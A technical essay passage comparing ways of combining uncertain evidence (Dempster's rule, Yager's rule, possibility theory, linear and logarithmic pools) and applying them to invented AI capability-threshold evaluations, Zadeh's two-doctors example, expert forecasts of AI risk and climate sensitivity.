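Probability is the special case in which a source puts all its mass on single outcomes, so belief and plausibility both equal the probability. Possibility theory is the special case in which the sets given mass are nested, each inside the next. Plausibility then equals possibility, and belief equals necessity. The red team's possibilities (C), for example, correspond to a mass of 0.2 on modest help, 0.3 on "modest or serious", 0.1 on everything except extreme help, and 0.4 on all four levels. The plausibility of serious help is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, the possibility C gave it.

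### Combining the benchmark and the trial

To combine A and B, the developer multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and assigns each product to the outcomes that the two sets have in common. B has no mass on "crossed", so the table has only two columns for B.

| | B: not crossed (0.6) | B: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A: crossed (0.5) | conflict, 0.30 | crossed, 0.20 |
| A: not crossed (0.1) | not crossed, 0.06 | not crossed, 0.04 |
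| A: unknown (0.4) | not crossed, 0.24 | unknown, 0.16 |

The totals are 0.20 for "crossed", 0.34 for "not crossed", 0.16 for "unknown" and 0.30 in conflict. The conflict, K, comes from multiplying A's support for "crossed" by B's support for "not crossed", since both cannot be right. The main combination rules all produce these totals but differ in how they treat the 0.30.

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Belief in "crossed" | Plausibility of "crossed" |
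|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | removes it and rescales the rest | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Yager | moves it to "unknown" | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Dubois-Prade | moves it to the union of the conflicting sets | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Smets | keeps it separate | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Dempster's rule divides each of the other totals by 1 − K, or 0.7 here. Lohn's example shows why by adding a second witness, Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. She and Mrs Peacock cannot both be reliable, so the jury can discard that case, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.40, which includes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for the case where only Mrs Peacock is reliable. The belief in Mustard's guilt therefore becomes 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. This is ordinary conditional probability applied to the witnesses' reliability, and it is sound if their reliabilities were independent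 and the jury had judged them correctly.

Ronald Yager's rule counts disagreement as ignorance instead of removing it and rescaling what remains. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, consider this a more honest reading of the evidence. In the example, Yager's rule gives a lower belief that the threshold has been crossed than Dempster's rule does, but a higher plausibility. A developer who needs positive support before acting would therefore be less worried under Yager's rule, while one who acts on anything plausible would be more worried.

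Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the smallest set that contains both sources' answers. With two outcomes, that set is "unknown", so the result matches Yager's. With four levels, the rules can differ. Suppose A had put its 0.5 on serious help alone and B had put its 0.6 on no help. Dubois and Prade's rule would move the 0.30 to "none or serious" and leave extreme help with a plausibility of 0.16. Yager's rule would move it to the set of all four levels and raise the plausibility of extreme help to 0.46, although neither source had put it above 0.4.

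Dubois and Prade also proposed a more cautious rule, which is the one Sentz and Ferson name after them. Like the maximum in possibility theory, it assumes only that at least one source is reliable. It takes the union of every pair of sets, whether or not they conflict. For A and B, it leaves 0.94 of the mass unknown, so the belief that the threshold was crossed is 0 and the plausibility is 0.94. Averaging the two sources' masses, another option in the survey, gives a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.65.

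Philippe Smets leaves the conflict on the empty set. One interpretation is that the true answer may be missing from the list of outcomes. Here the list is complete, because the model has either crossed the threshold or not, so the 0.30 suggests that a source is wrong or that the two sources answer different questions. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive the rule from the principle of least commitment, under which analysts should not claim more support than their evidence gives them. A practical advantage of the rule is that readers can calculate Dempster's and Yager's results from all four totals, whereas they can't recover the conflict from Dempster's result alone.

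Sentz and Ferson describe a formula by Toshiyuki Inagaki that has Dempster's and Yager's rules as special cases. A single parameter determines how much of the conflict is assigned to ignorance. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing this parameter, so a developer would still have to decide how to treat the conflict.

### Bounds, order and copies

Lohn warns that combining conflicting sources can invalidate the common reading of belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability, which Sentz and Ferson use. For example, A's bounds are 50% and 90%, and B's are 0% and 40%, so no probability satisfies both. Dempster's interval, from 29% to 51%, lies mostly in B's range and in the gap between the two. It summarises the support that remains after rescaling, and the true probability may lie outside it.

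Under Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which sources are combined. If the developer merges C's masses into the same three categories, C assigns 0.2 to "not crossed" and 0.8 to "unknown". Combining A and B first and then adding C gives a belief of 0.43 that the model has not crossed the threshold. Combining B and C first and then adding A gives 0.37. Yager's remedy is to multiply all the masses before moving any conflict to ignorance, which also gives 0.37. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order. Applied to all three sources, it gives a belief of 0.24 and a plausibility of 0.44 that the model has crossed the threshold.

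Neither rule protects against double counting. Combining A with a copy of itself under Dempster's rule raises the belief that the threshold has been crossed from 0.5 to 0.72, although the copy adds no evidence.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book, and returned to the subject in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and both assign 0.01 to a brain tumour.

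The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, and the product of their masses for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products are in conflict, so K is 0.9999. Dempster's rule gives the tumour

0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The rule assigns certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. The same could happen with capability evaluations. If one source gave 0.99 to no help, another gave 0.99 to serious help, and both gave 0.01 to modest help, the rule would give modest help a belief of 1. The developer would conclude that the model was below the threshold, although one source had given 0.99 to its being above.

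Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 unknown. Sentz and Ferson point out that this may be counterintuitive too, because the belief is far lower than either doctor's. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.02. This result seems closest to what a third doctor would conclude from the two opinions.

The result is extreme because each doctor gives zero support to the other's diagnosis and assigns nothing to "unknown", which rules out the diagnosis the other thinks almost certain. A Bayesian who multiplied the probabilities with a uniform prior would also find the tumour certain. If each doctor had given 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others, the combined probability of a tumour would be only 0.5%.

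Discounting the doctors' opinions, by moving some of their support to "unknown", has a similar effect. With a reliability of 0.9, each doctor gives 0.891 to the preferred diagnosis, 0.009 to the tumour and 0.1 to "unknown". Dempster's rule then gives the tumour a belief of about 1%, and meningitis and concussion about 47% each. Even with a reliability of 0.999, the tumour gets only about 6%. A developer who used the undiscounted result would therefore need to be sure of both sources' reliability to within a fraction of a percent.

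### Whether the rule or its inputs are at fault

Defenders of Dempster's rule attribute Zadeh's result to the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, documentation for a statistics package called dst, cites a 2005 paper in which Rolf Haenni argued that the result comes more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from the rule. It then proposes a different model, in which each doctor considers only two diagnoses, with a separate statement that the patient has the disease named by one doctor or the other. Applying Dempster's rule to this model gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and a plausibility of about 0.02 to the tumour.

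That answer is sensible, but it comes mostly from the added "or" statement, which replaces the assumption that both doctors are right with the assumption that at least one is. The calculation then gives the same result as the cautious union rule. The example shows that Dempster's rule can give a good answer if the analyst deals with the conflict when building the model. Milan Daniel writes that people often misunderstand the aspects of belief combination that concern dependence between inputs, the reliability of their sources and conflicts between them.

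Critics respond that a rule is itself defective if it breaks down when its inputs are slightly wrong. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* says the rule has a "dictatorial power" and claims to prove a contradiction in the theory's foundations. It recommends a rival rule, PCR5, which returns each piece of conflicting support to the outcomes involved in that conflict.

Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025) argue in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* that analysts should replace belief functions with possibility theory and combine sources by taking the minimum of their possibilities. They report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible in Zadeh's example. But the minimum for each is 0, because one doctor gives it a possibility of 1 and the other gives it 0. Only the tumour keeps a possibility above 0, and rescaling would raise it to 1, which reproduces Zadeh's result.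 The figures they report come from taking the maximum instead, which assumes that only one of the doctors needs to be right.

Changing the theory therefore doesn't settle the matter. With either belief functions or possibility theory, an analyst who trusts both doctors completely will favour the tumour, and one who trusts only one of them, without knowing which, will reject it. Dempster's rule does follow from its assumptions, as its defenders say, but a conflict of 0.9999 makes it hard to believe that both doctors are reliable, and rescaling hides this. For capability evaluations, where nobody knows the reliabilities precisely, the critics' concern about small errors matters more. Bychkova and colleagues usefully suggest reporting K as a warning instead of using it to rescale.

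### Lohn's proposal for AI risk

Lohn proposes belief functions for questions about AI catastrophe, where uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers form a triplet like the one for the die, written [C, N, I], where C is the evidence for catastrophe, N is the evidence against it and I is ignorance.

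For his two experts, at 15% and 20%, the result depends heavily on whether the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe.

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
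| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The first row treats the experts as two independent witnesses for a catastrophe, with none against it. The belief is one minus the chance that both are uninformative, 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. Ten such experts at 15% each would produce a belief of 0.80. This treatment makes sense if each expert has separate evidence that could establish the danger and none that could refute it. Some capability tests are close to this case, because a success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. But the treatment badly misrepresents an expert who says 15% to mean that a catastrophe is unlikely.

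The last two rows show that trusting the experts less can increase the belief in a catastrophe. At 30% reliability, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.078 instead of 0.042. Discounting weakens the evidence both for and against a catastrophe, and most of these experts' evidence was against it.

Lohn's figures also show why K is a poor measure of disagreement. If the remainder is counted as evidence against a catastrophe, the two experts have a conflict of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 between A and B, even though the experts nearly agree and A and B support opposite verdicts. K is high for the experts because each divides all their support between incompatible outcomes and assigns none to "unknown". Even two experts who both said 50% would have a conflict of 0.5. A developer who uses K as a warning should therefore also look at the individual masses.

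For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests a logarithmic pool of the triplets. With the experts at 30% reliability, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], so ignorance stays at 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule lowers it to about 0.5. But the method handles zeros badly. In the invented example, B puts no mass on "crossed" only because it found no evidence of uplift, and it leaves 0.4 unknown. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 0 is 0, so the pool would erase all of A's support for "crossed".

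### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

The formula leaves out I, which has the effect of dividing the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. For the die with a star on one of its three visible sides, the formula gives 1/3. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25. Lohn adds that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. But splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives a probability of 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, about twice the formula's result.

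With so little evidence, the formula is also unstable. Swapping the 0.001 and the 0.003 would raise the probability from 25% to 75%, although 99.6% of the triplet would still be ignorance. With [0.001, 0, 0.999], the probability would be 100%, and with complete ignorance it is undefined. The formula would also give 100% for the expert in the first row of the table, whose triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Lohn allows that people with such triplets may mean belief when they speak of probability, but an analyst who applied the formula to their triplets would get a badly wrong answer.

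The choice of conversion affects one of Lohn's main points. In a study of extinction risk from AI, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. If the ignorance were split equally, however, those triplets would give probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.50. The groups' probabilities would then differ by a factor of two instead of 250, so the triplets would no longer explain the study's figures.

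Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules can produce strange and varied results, and calls this an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities. He replies that the main aim is to describe risk more clearly, and cites Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, who agrees that they offer a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl objects that a belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. The two extra questions are still useful. A developer could ask every assessor how strong the evidence is on each side of a capability threshold and publish the answers without combining them.

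### A test on human-rights cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested several ways of combining evidence on 1,000 cases with known outcomes from the European Court of Human Rights. Each method had to predict from the facts whether the court had found at least one violation, which it had in 89.8% of the cases. A case usually had 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts. A program based on word frequencies scored each paragraph, and each method combined a case's scores into a prediction. For Dempster's rule, Saka gave every paragraph an ignorance of 0.25.

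Saka measured how often each method ranked a case with a violation above one without. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. A simple average of the paragraph scores did so 83.4% of the time, multiplying Bayesian odds 81.7%, and Dempster's rule only 54.1%. When Saka accepted answers only where a method's confidence was high, about three quarters of the answers based on Dempster's rule were wrong.

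Saka explains that a long chain of confident sources pushes Dempster's rule towards certainty. For example, suppose each of 20 paragraphs gives 0.45 to a violation, 0.30 to no violation and 0.25 to "unknown". Each is weak evidence, but the rule combines them into a belief of over 99% in a violation. That would be right if the paragraphs were independent evidence, but not if they describe the same events and the same program scored them all.

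Multiplying Bayesian odds relies on the same independence assumption and can fail in the same way. In a later part of the study, it gave 96% of cases a probability of exactly 0.000, until Saka reduced the weight of each paragraph in longer cases. The test is therefore better evidence against treating overlapping paragraphs as independent than against belief functions in general. Saka also reports results for Dempster's rule at only one level of ignorance, and a higher level might have made those results less overconfident.

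In a separate experiment, two language models scored the paragraphs of 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without. The experiment measured calibration error, the average gap between a method's stated confidence and how often it is right. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave a single probability for each whole case, the error was about 0.16. It rose to about 0.46 when Saka used the fusion methods to combine the model's paragraph scores. With GPT-5.5, it rose from about 0.21 to 0.46. A simple average of Claude's paragraph scores kept the error at 0.16, so the fusion methods caused the increase, not the scores.

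Saka attributes the increase mainly to the prior in the Bayesian calculation, not to Dempster's rule. The calculation assumed a 90% chance of a violation, as in the training data, while the rate in the sample was 50%. Saka writes that this pulled the predictions towards a violation, but in the study's worked example it pulled the prediction away from one. The model scored nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, all leaning towards a violation, and the court found one, but the calculation gave a probability of 12%. It treated every score below 0.90 as evidence against a violation because it assumed that each score already included the 90% prior. A developer would make the same mistake by dividing out a prior that the assessors never held.

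Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company that might sell the kind of system the study favours, one that decides which cases to automate and which to send to a lawyer. The company has a less obvious interest in the finding that Dempster's rule failed, but the study has a single author and covers one court. Capability evaluation also differs from the study's setting because it has few sources and no later judgment to check them against. The closest parallel would be a developer who treated every benchmark question or red-team transcript as a separate source, which would create the same long chain of overlapping evidence. Saka did not test the much shorter chain involved in combining two or three whole evaluations.

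## What each rule does with extreme or poorly understood outcomes

The combination rules disagree most about extreme help, the outcome a developer would most want to rule out. In the invented example, the benchmark (A) gives it a 15% probability and the red team (C) 10%, but the novice trial (B) gives it zero. The table shows each rule's combined result for this level.

| Rule | Result for extreme help |
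|---|---|
| Linear pool | probability 0.083 |
| Logarithmic pool | probability 0 |
| Bayesian product | probability 0 |
| Ordinal maximum | none (the combined grade stops at "serious") |
| Possibilistic maximum | possibility 0.5 |
| Rescaled minimum | possibility 0.29 |
| Adaptive rule | possibility 0.3 |
| Dempster's rule (A and B only) | belief 0, plausibility 0.51 |

Probabilities and possibilities are on different scales, so a possibility of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance. The ordinal maximum is the most cautious rule for grades, but it leaves out extreme help because no assessor chose that grade, even though two gave it a real chance. In the belief-function result, A's undivided support for "crossed" adds to the plausibility of extreme help but not to the belief in it.

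### The veto

Both zero probabilities in the table come from B. A source has a veto if giving an outcome zero probability removes that outcome from the combined result, whatever the other sources report. Every source has a veto under the logarithmic pool and the Bayesian product, because zero multiplied by anything is zero, but none has one under the linear pool.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) defines each pool as the distribution that is closest to those of the sources, which helps to explain the difference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

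D(q ‖ p) = the sum over all levels h of q(h) × ln( q(h) / p(h) )

The logarithmic pool is the distribution q that minimises the weighted sum of D(q ‖ pᵢ) over the sources. B gives extreme help zero probability, and this zero is in the denominator, so the sum is infinite unless q also gives extreme help zero probability. The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of D(pᵢ ‖ q) instead. This puts q in the denominator, so q can't be zero for any level to which a source with nonzero weight gives a nonzero probability.

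Reducing B's weight would not remove its veto. Even at a weight of 1%, a zero from B would make the logarithmic pool's probability of extreme help zero, while a probability of 0.001 from B would lower it by only about 7% before rescaling.

Very small probabilities also have a large effect. If B's assessor moves 0.001 from no help to extreme help, the logarithmic pool gives extreme help 3.1% and the Bayesian product gives it 0.02%, while the linear pool hardly changes. The logarithmic pool gives 6.5% if the assessor moves 0.01 instead, and 0.3% if the assessor moves one in a million. A small trial is not enough to distinguish between probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and one in a million, so a developer who replaces zeros with a minimum value largely determines the answer by choosing that value.

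Possibility theory has a milder form of the veto. If B's possibility for extreme help had been 0 instead of 0.2, the rescaled minimum would also be 0, but the adaptive rule would still return 0.3 because it also uses the maximum when the sources conflict.

The logarithmic pool and the Bayesian product both multiply probabilities, so if one source puts the chance of a crossed threshold at 0 and another puts it at 1, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that software that returns 50% in this case is following a convention rather than the rule itself. A developer should therefore check for this kind of contradiction before trusting a combined figure of 50%.

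*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists as a disadvantage of the linear pool that no single agent can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. But its agents use a zero to block outcomes they detest, whereas an evaluator's zero is a claim about what a model can do. Letting one evaluator rule out the most dangerous outcome would be reasonable only if that evaluator could prove the outcome impossible.

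Developers can discourage careless zeros through their choice of scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares two rules that both reward assessors for reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the assessor gave to what happened, so a zero for an event that happens scores minus infinity. The quadratic score depends on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Under this rule, an assessor who believes the chance of an event is 0.1% but writes zero would lose only 0.000002 points on average. Nobody will ever score forecasts of extreme help, but assessors who have learned to avoid zeros on seed questions may also avoid them in those forecasts.

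### Dilution and saturation

The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because one source's warning is diluted as sources that give no warning are added. Suppose ten evaluations each report a probability of extreme help. One gives 0.10 and the other nine give zero, so the average is 0.01. If the nine tested thoroughly for extreme help, 0.01 may be too high. But if they didn't test for it, their zeros aren't evidence of safety and shouldn't lower the estimate. Adding ten more evaluations that report zero without testing for it would halve the average to 0.005. Averaging only the sources that tested for extreme help would give 0.10.

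Taking the maximum prevents dilution but can end up excluding nothing. Each source probably has some level of help that it cannot assess, and a careful assessor would give that level a possibility of 1. If the sources' unassessed levels together cover the whole scale, the maximum is 1 everywhere. This result, called saturation, is the same as complete ignorance, even though every source provided some information.

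With belief functions, the union rule can lose information even when the sources agree. Under this rule, the combined belief in a claim is the product of the sources' beliefs in it. If ten sources each assign a belief of 0.8 to the claim that extreme help is impossible, the combined belief is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The possibilistic maximum would leave the certainty at 0.8, because under that rule the certainty changes only when a source disagrees.

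### Sixteen experts and one dissenter

Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model*, compared several of these rules on a real disagreement about climate change. In 1995, Morgan and Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. Each gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The usual estimate at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C. One expert was certain that the figure was below 1.5°C, while the other 15 gave that an average probability of 18%.

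Ha-Duong objects to averaging because it gives more weight to views with more supporters, whereas scientists should judge a theory on its merits. Ha-Duong instead divides the experts into schools of thought and combines their opinions in two stages. One school, of three experts, allowed anything from cooling to warming well above 6°C. A second, of four, excluded cooling but allowed warming above 8°C. A third, of eight, excluded both extremes, and the dissenter was the only member of the fourth.

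Within each school, Ha-Duong assumed that every expert was reliable but that they shared evidence, and used Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, which keeps the stronger of two supports for a claim. If two experts each give a claim a support of 0.5 and leave the rest unknown, the cautious rule returns 0.5, while Dempster's rule returns 0.75. Between schools, Ha-Duong used the union rule, which assumes that at least one school is right.

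Ha-Duong applied each method both to the original probabilities and to possibilities derived from them with the betting method described earlier. The table gives the belief and plausibility of each temperature range, or a single number where the two are equal.

| Method | Input | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | probabilities | 0.23–0.24 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
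| Dempster, experts 80% reliable | probabilities | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Union of all experts | probabilities | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.86 |
| Schools of thought | probabilities | 0.79–1 | 0–0.16 | 0–0.06 |
| Average | possibilities | 0.07–0.69 | 0.27–0.93 | 0–0.45 |
| Dempster, experts 80% reliable | possibilities | 0.02–0.03 | 0.97–0.98 | 0 |
| Union of all experts | possibilities | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Schools of thought | possibilities | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.61 |

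Dempster's rule gives warming above 4.5°C a chance of 0.00, although 13 of the 16 experts considered it possible. The rule treats the experts as independent, so it turns their shared preference for the middle of the range into near-certainty. Taking the union of all the experts' possibilities instead puts 99% of the mass on "unknown".

The two-stage method fails badly when it starts from probabilities. Experts in the same school gave different probabilities, which the first stage counts as conflict. The conflict reached 0.86 in two schools and 1.00 in the school of eight, leaving them almost no support to pass on. The method is meant to protect minorities from the majority, but here the dissenter determined most of the result against 15 other experts, because a school of one has no internal conflict.

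When the forecasts were expressed as possibilities, the conflict within schools was at most 0.14, and the method gave a more balanced result. Warming above 4.5°C had a plausibility of 0.48 in the school with the widest forecasts and 0.26 in the school that excluded only cooling. Combining these two with the union rule gives 1 − 0.52 × 0.74, or about 0.61. The other two schools, with nine experts between them, gave such warming almost no plausibility, but under the union rule their forecasts can't lower the result.

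Two members of the school of eight also, in effect, vetoed an outcome. They gave zero probability to warming between 4.5 and 6°C, while the other six gave it some. The first stage assumes that all the members are reliable, so the two zeros ruled out that range for the whole school. Ha-Duong doubts such zeros in general, because interviews are coarse and an expert who wrote zero might have accepted a very small chance. To allow for this, the study moved 0.1% of each expert's support to "unknown", which made the calculation possible but did not weaken the veto.

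The result also depends on how the analyst groups the experts into schools. When Ha-Duong merged the two schools that allowed strong warming, the plausibility of warming above 4.5°C fell from 0.61 to 0.15. Ha-Duong had grouped the experts by the shape of their answers, which is convenient but circular. Ha-Duong suggests grouping them by better evidence, such as who had published together, what they said in the interviews, and how they describe their field.

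Ha-Duong compared the results with the research available by 2008. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged a sensitivity below 1.5°C very unlikely (less than a 10% chance), while several studies still gave substantial probability to values above 4.5°C. The method of schools had therefore preserved a high outcome that later researchers took seriously, but it had also left the dissenter's range fully plausible. Ha-Duong attributes the latter to a change in scientific opinion since 1995 rather than to the method. The method keeps a minority view without indicating whether it deserves to be kept.

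Capability evaluators could group sources by method rather than by result. A developer can run dozens of benchmarks for the cost of one trial, and the benchmarks would then outweigh the trial in a plain average. Combining the benchmarks into one result first would prevent this. In the invented example, grouping matters little for extreme help, because its possibility is 0.4 or 0.5 whichever two sources the developer combines first, using the rescaled minimum for that pair and then the maximum with the third source.

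### Untested and unlisted outcomes

A zero or a low number can arise in three situations. The evaluators may have tested for an outcome and found good evidence against it, listed it but never tested for it, or never listed it. The table shows how an assessor can record each situation.

| Form of report | Tested and ruled out | Never tested | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | a very low probability | no report for that outcome | a probability for "something else" |
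| Grades | a lower grade | a note saying "not assessed" | no way to record it |
| Possibilities | a possibility near 0 | a possibility of 1 | "something else", with a possibility of 1 |
| Masses | support for sets that leave it out | mass on the whole set | mass on the empty set |

An assessor assigning probabilities can easily confuse an untested outcome with an unlikely one, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and there may be nothing left for the untested outcome. B's zero could have arisen this way. Suppose the trial's tasks were so simple that participants with either serious or extreme help would have finished them. The trial could then support a probability of 5% for "serious or extreme", but it would give no basis for dividing that 5% between the two.

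The developer can divide B's 5% between serious and extreme help in the proportion given by the other sources. In both A and C, serious help is three times as likely as extreme help, so B's probability of extreme help becomes 1.25%. The logarithmic pool then gives extreme help 7.1% instead of zero, close to the linear pool's new figure of 8.8%. Most of the gap between the two pools therefore came from how B's assessor recorded something the trial had not measured. In possibility theory, B would give serious and extreme help the same degree, 0.3, and the rescaled minimum for extreme help would rise from 0.29 to 0.43.

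Unlisted outcomes are harder to handle. Jackson and colleagues say that the open-ended abilities of AI systems lead to new kinds of failure that are hard to list in advance. Even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks, risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios. Participants in their workshop concluded that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. Lower bounds can still help a developer compare safeguards, but a decision about a threshold may need an upper bound. And an estimate is a lower bound only if the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

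The four levels in the invented example are an incomplete list. They all describe help to an attacker, so they omit harm that a model causes without one. A developer could add "something else" with a probability such as 2%, but that number would be a guess. It would also be hard to update, because nobody can say how likely a benchmark score would be if something unspecified were true.

With belief functions, an assessor can put mass on the empty set to express the belief that the true outcome isn't on the list. In Ha-Duong's example, a coin toss has the listed outcomes heads and tails, and mass on the empty set represents the belief that the coin will land on its edge, break or disappear. But combining conflicting sources also puts mass on the empty set, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects a missing outcome or a conflict. Adding "something else" as a separate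 outcome would remove the ambiguity.

### Expected loss when the tail is a guess

The treatment of extreme help matters more once a developer considers the harm it could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious help would cause a loss of 1, extreme help a loss of 100, and anything less no loss. The expected loss is the probability of each level multiplied by its loss:

Linear pool: 0.267 × 1 + 0.083 × 100 = 8.6

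Logarithmic pool: 0.247 × 1 + 0 × 100 = 0.25

The chance of a crossed threshold is 35% under the linear pool and 25% under the logarithmic pool, but the linear pool's expected loss is about 35 times as large. Extreme help accounts for 97% of the linear pool's loss and none of the logarithmic pool's, because B's probability for it is zero. Changing that zero to 0.001 raises the logarithmic pool's expected loss to 3.4, and dividing B's 5% between serious and extreme help raises it to 7.3.

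A's 15% and C's 10% for extreme help may be no better founded than B's zero. If both were ten times too high, and the excess probability belonged to serious help, the linear pool's expected loss would fall from 8.6 to 1.2. The loss of 100 is also a guess, and any error in it multiplies the errors in the probabilities.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI deserve little authority. These estimates vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the expert forecasters' estimates. The essay contrasts this with asteroid impacts. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones because a physical relationship connects size and frequency. No comparable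 relationship connects the small harms that AI has caused to the large ones people fear.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it can't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. In the essay's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the quadratic score.

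The essay adds that the logarithmic score punishes low estimates so severely that it encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. But for a forecaster who considers 1% and 0.01% equally plausible, the best report under that score is the average, about 0.5%. Although this is close to the higher figure, it is also the correct probability for calculating an expected loss. High estimates of rare harms can therefore be reasonable, though they are suspect when forecasters have no grounds for the range itself.

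The essay's criticism concerns public policy, where governments must justify the costs they impose on others. The essay accepts that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer can reasonably use a guessed probability to decide how much to spend on further tests if it also repeats the calculation with other guesses.

The other theories give ranges instead of a single expected loss. Dempster's combination of A and B is consistent with any expected loss from 0.3 to 51, depending on which outcomes the uncommitted support belongs to. If the possibilities from the rescaled minimum are treated as upper bounds on probabilities, the range is 0 to 29. Ranges this wide are rarely enough to settle a decision, but they show how much the figure of 8.6 depends on guesses about extreme help.

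### Attackers who choose the best route

Averages describe chance events better than deliberate attacks, because a saboteur looks for the weakest point in a power grid and a storm does not. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) therefore separates risk analysis, which uses probabilities and expected losses, from adversary analysis, which is a search for the worst possible outcome.

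Their example is a local power grid with three kinds of blackout and enough money to prevent one of them.

| Blackout | Probability | Energy not delivered (MWh) | Expected loss after preventing it (MWh) | Worst case after preventing it (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | 0.10 | 15 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Somewhat likely, large | 0.05 | 20 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Rare, severe | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 20 |

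A planner who wants the lowest expected loss would prevent the frequent blackout. A planner who fears an attacker would prevent the rare blackout, since an attacker who could cause any of the three would choose that one. Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that neither analysis can replace the other and that each reveals weaknesses the other does not.

The same reasoning seems to support taking the maximum of several capability evaluations. Suppose an attacker could use a model in three ways, with success rates of 2%, 3% and 20%. The average is 8.3%, but an attacker who knew the rates would choose the third way and succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who did not know them might choose a worse one, so the maximum is an upper limit on that attacker's success rate.

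If three evaluations measure three different routes, the developer should take the highest result, because an attacker can choose between the routes. If they are three estimates of the same route, the attacker has no such choice, and the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error. When the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, the highest of three estimates will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten will be 1.5 too high.

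In the invented example, the argument supports taking the maximum of B and C but not of all three sources. B measured what novices can do with the model, and C assessed what experts can get from it. An attacker may be able to recruit an expert, so the higher of the two grades is the relevant one. A's benchmark is an indirect measure of the model's knowledge, not another way to use the model. The maximum of B and C is "modest", which is below the threshold, and adding A would raise it to "serious". A developer might still have good reason to act on A's result, but would need to argue that B and C may have missed some capabilities.

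The attacker argument also leaves open whether anyone will attack, because the number of people with both the motive and the means is unpredictable, even though a rational attacker's choice of route may be predictable. Calculating an expected loss therefore still requires a probability of attack.

### Which catastrophes count

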